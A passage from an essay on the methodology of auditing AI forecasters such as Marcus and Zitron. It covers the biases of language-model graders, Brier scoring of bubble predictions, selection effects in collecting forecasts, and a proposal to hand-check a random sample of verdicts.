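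davegoldblatt's defence was that the overall pattern means something even if single verdicts are debatable. That holds for random mistakes. If Claude wrongly switched one verdict in ten between "supported" and "not supported", an observed 57% would correspond to a true figure of about 59%. It doesn't hold for mistakes that lean one way. A language model might be too kind to language models, or too ready to accept a confident criticism, and then all 2,218 verdicts would lean with it. davegoldblatt also said that Claude and ChatGPT agreed on the clearest groups of claims. But the two models learned from much of the same text, so they are less independent than two people with different opinions of Marcus.

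Language models can now grade people who never set out to be forecasters. *Hall of Fame*, a page on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website, uses a language model's grades to rank Hacker News users by how well their 2015 comments anticipated the next ten years. The top user averages 3.83, an A−, over 25 grades. One A+ went to a comment that stressed isolating a browser's processes from each other for security, which is how browsers developed. Another went to someone described as "clear-eyed" about the complexity of a programming language, which sounds like a good description of 2015 rather than a forecast. A model grading with hindsight may give credit for foresight to any sensible remark. Adding comments that predicted the opposite would show how often the model grades those highly too.

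### Early or wrong?

Everyone who graded bubble claims in the spring of 2026 did so before the market fell. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 17.9%. AI shares rose briefly and then fell again, according to *Wall Street's sugar high quickly disappears as Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Associated Press, 2026). In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus pointed out that he had been warning since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wrote that the bubble looked to have finally popped.

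An auditor who repeated the work today would surely contradict fewer than 41% of his bubble claims. The March figure is oddly high, because a prediction that a bubble will burst can't fail until its deadline passes. Either the 26 or so contradicted claims had deadlines that had passed or included something else checkable, or Claude marked "not yet" as "no". Readers can't tell which, because there is no evidence trail.

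The fall in share prices doesn't prove Marcus right either. He notes that the software company Oracle has lost about 61% since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. This supports the Oracle remark, but a warning from August 2023 has to be compared with prices at that time. The cause of the fall also matters, because Marcus had argued that AI companies would have no lasting technical advantage, would have to cut prices and would struggle to make profits. Nvidia also had an interim chief executive by mid-November, and a grader would have to decide how much of the fall was due to that.

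Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complains that anyone who calls a bubble early hears that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He has a point, since nobody can reliably time a crash, but a forecaster who can't time it should give it a modest probability each year. Suppose a crash comes in the fourth year. Someone who said 25% every year gets a better average Brier score (0.19) than someone who said 80% every year (0.49). Even saying 50% every year would have scored better than saying 80%.

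Graders must also decide whether to give optimists credit for predictions that come true late. Kurzweil's 86% includes 12 predictions that missed by a year or two, and Luu observes that other futurists count things that took up to twenty times longer than they had said. A grader who accepts "early, not wrong" as a defense of predictions of a crash has to accept it for predictions of immortality too. Luu cares little about whether particular companies fail. If OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt tomorrow, Zitron would deserve credit for a financial forecast, but his claim that the models had stopped improving would still be wrong. A fair audit therefore needs separate grades for financial forecasts and claims about capabilities.

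### The same rules for everybody

Nobody has graded Marcus and Zitron by the same rules. Marcus was more right than wrong in davegoldblatt's audit, and Luu found Zitron "wrong on roughly everything", but much of that difference could come from the rules. Luu agrees with Zitron that Google's search has serious quality problems and that its advertisements have come to look like results. Under davegoldblatt's method, each of these complaints would count as a supported claim every time Zitron made it. Luu's method would drop most of Marcus's entries, which are true but dull, and "hitting a wall" would be among the most prominent that remained. Marcus might still come out ahead under a shared method.

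People who expect a great deal from AI fare badly when the auditor collects only striking statements. *2025 in AI predictions* gives brief verdicts on forecasts by many people. One had predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2%, so the verdict was "False", which a reader can quickly check. Another had predicted that a small model which never stops learning would match GPT-4 within six months. The verdict was again "False", but no reason was given. People write down and remember bold forecasts, so a collection like this will usually make its subjects look more reckless than they were. The Reddit list of Zitron's failures probably had the same bias, but against someone sceptical of AI.

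A reviewer's earlier reading and opinions can also affect which predictions they collect. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) reviewed the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Garfinkel explained afterwards that his examples came from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists he had read a few years earlier, which had left him with a worse impression of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected. He thought this was relevant to how representative the examples were, and the post hadn't mentioned it. Critics of a commentator also tend to count vague failed predictions as evidence while dismissing vague successful ones because they carried no probability. An auditor can avoid this inconsistency by including both or excluding both.

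Checking a random sample of the verdicts by hand would test much of this. At five minutes per verdict, checking all 2,218 of Marcus's claims would take about 185 hours, but checking 100 would take a little over eight and would be enough to estimate the share of wrong verdicts to within about ten percentage points. The checker should work from the original posts, since a list of extracted claims leaves out anything the models missed, and should write down a verdict before seeing Claude's. Ideally two people would do it, one who likes Marcus and one who doesn't.
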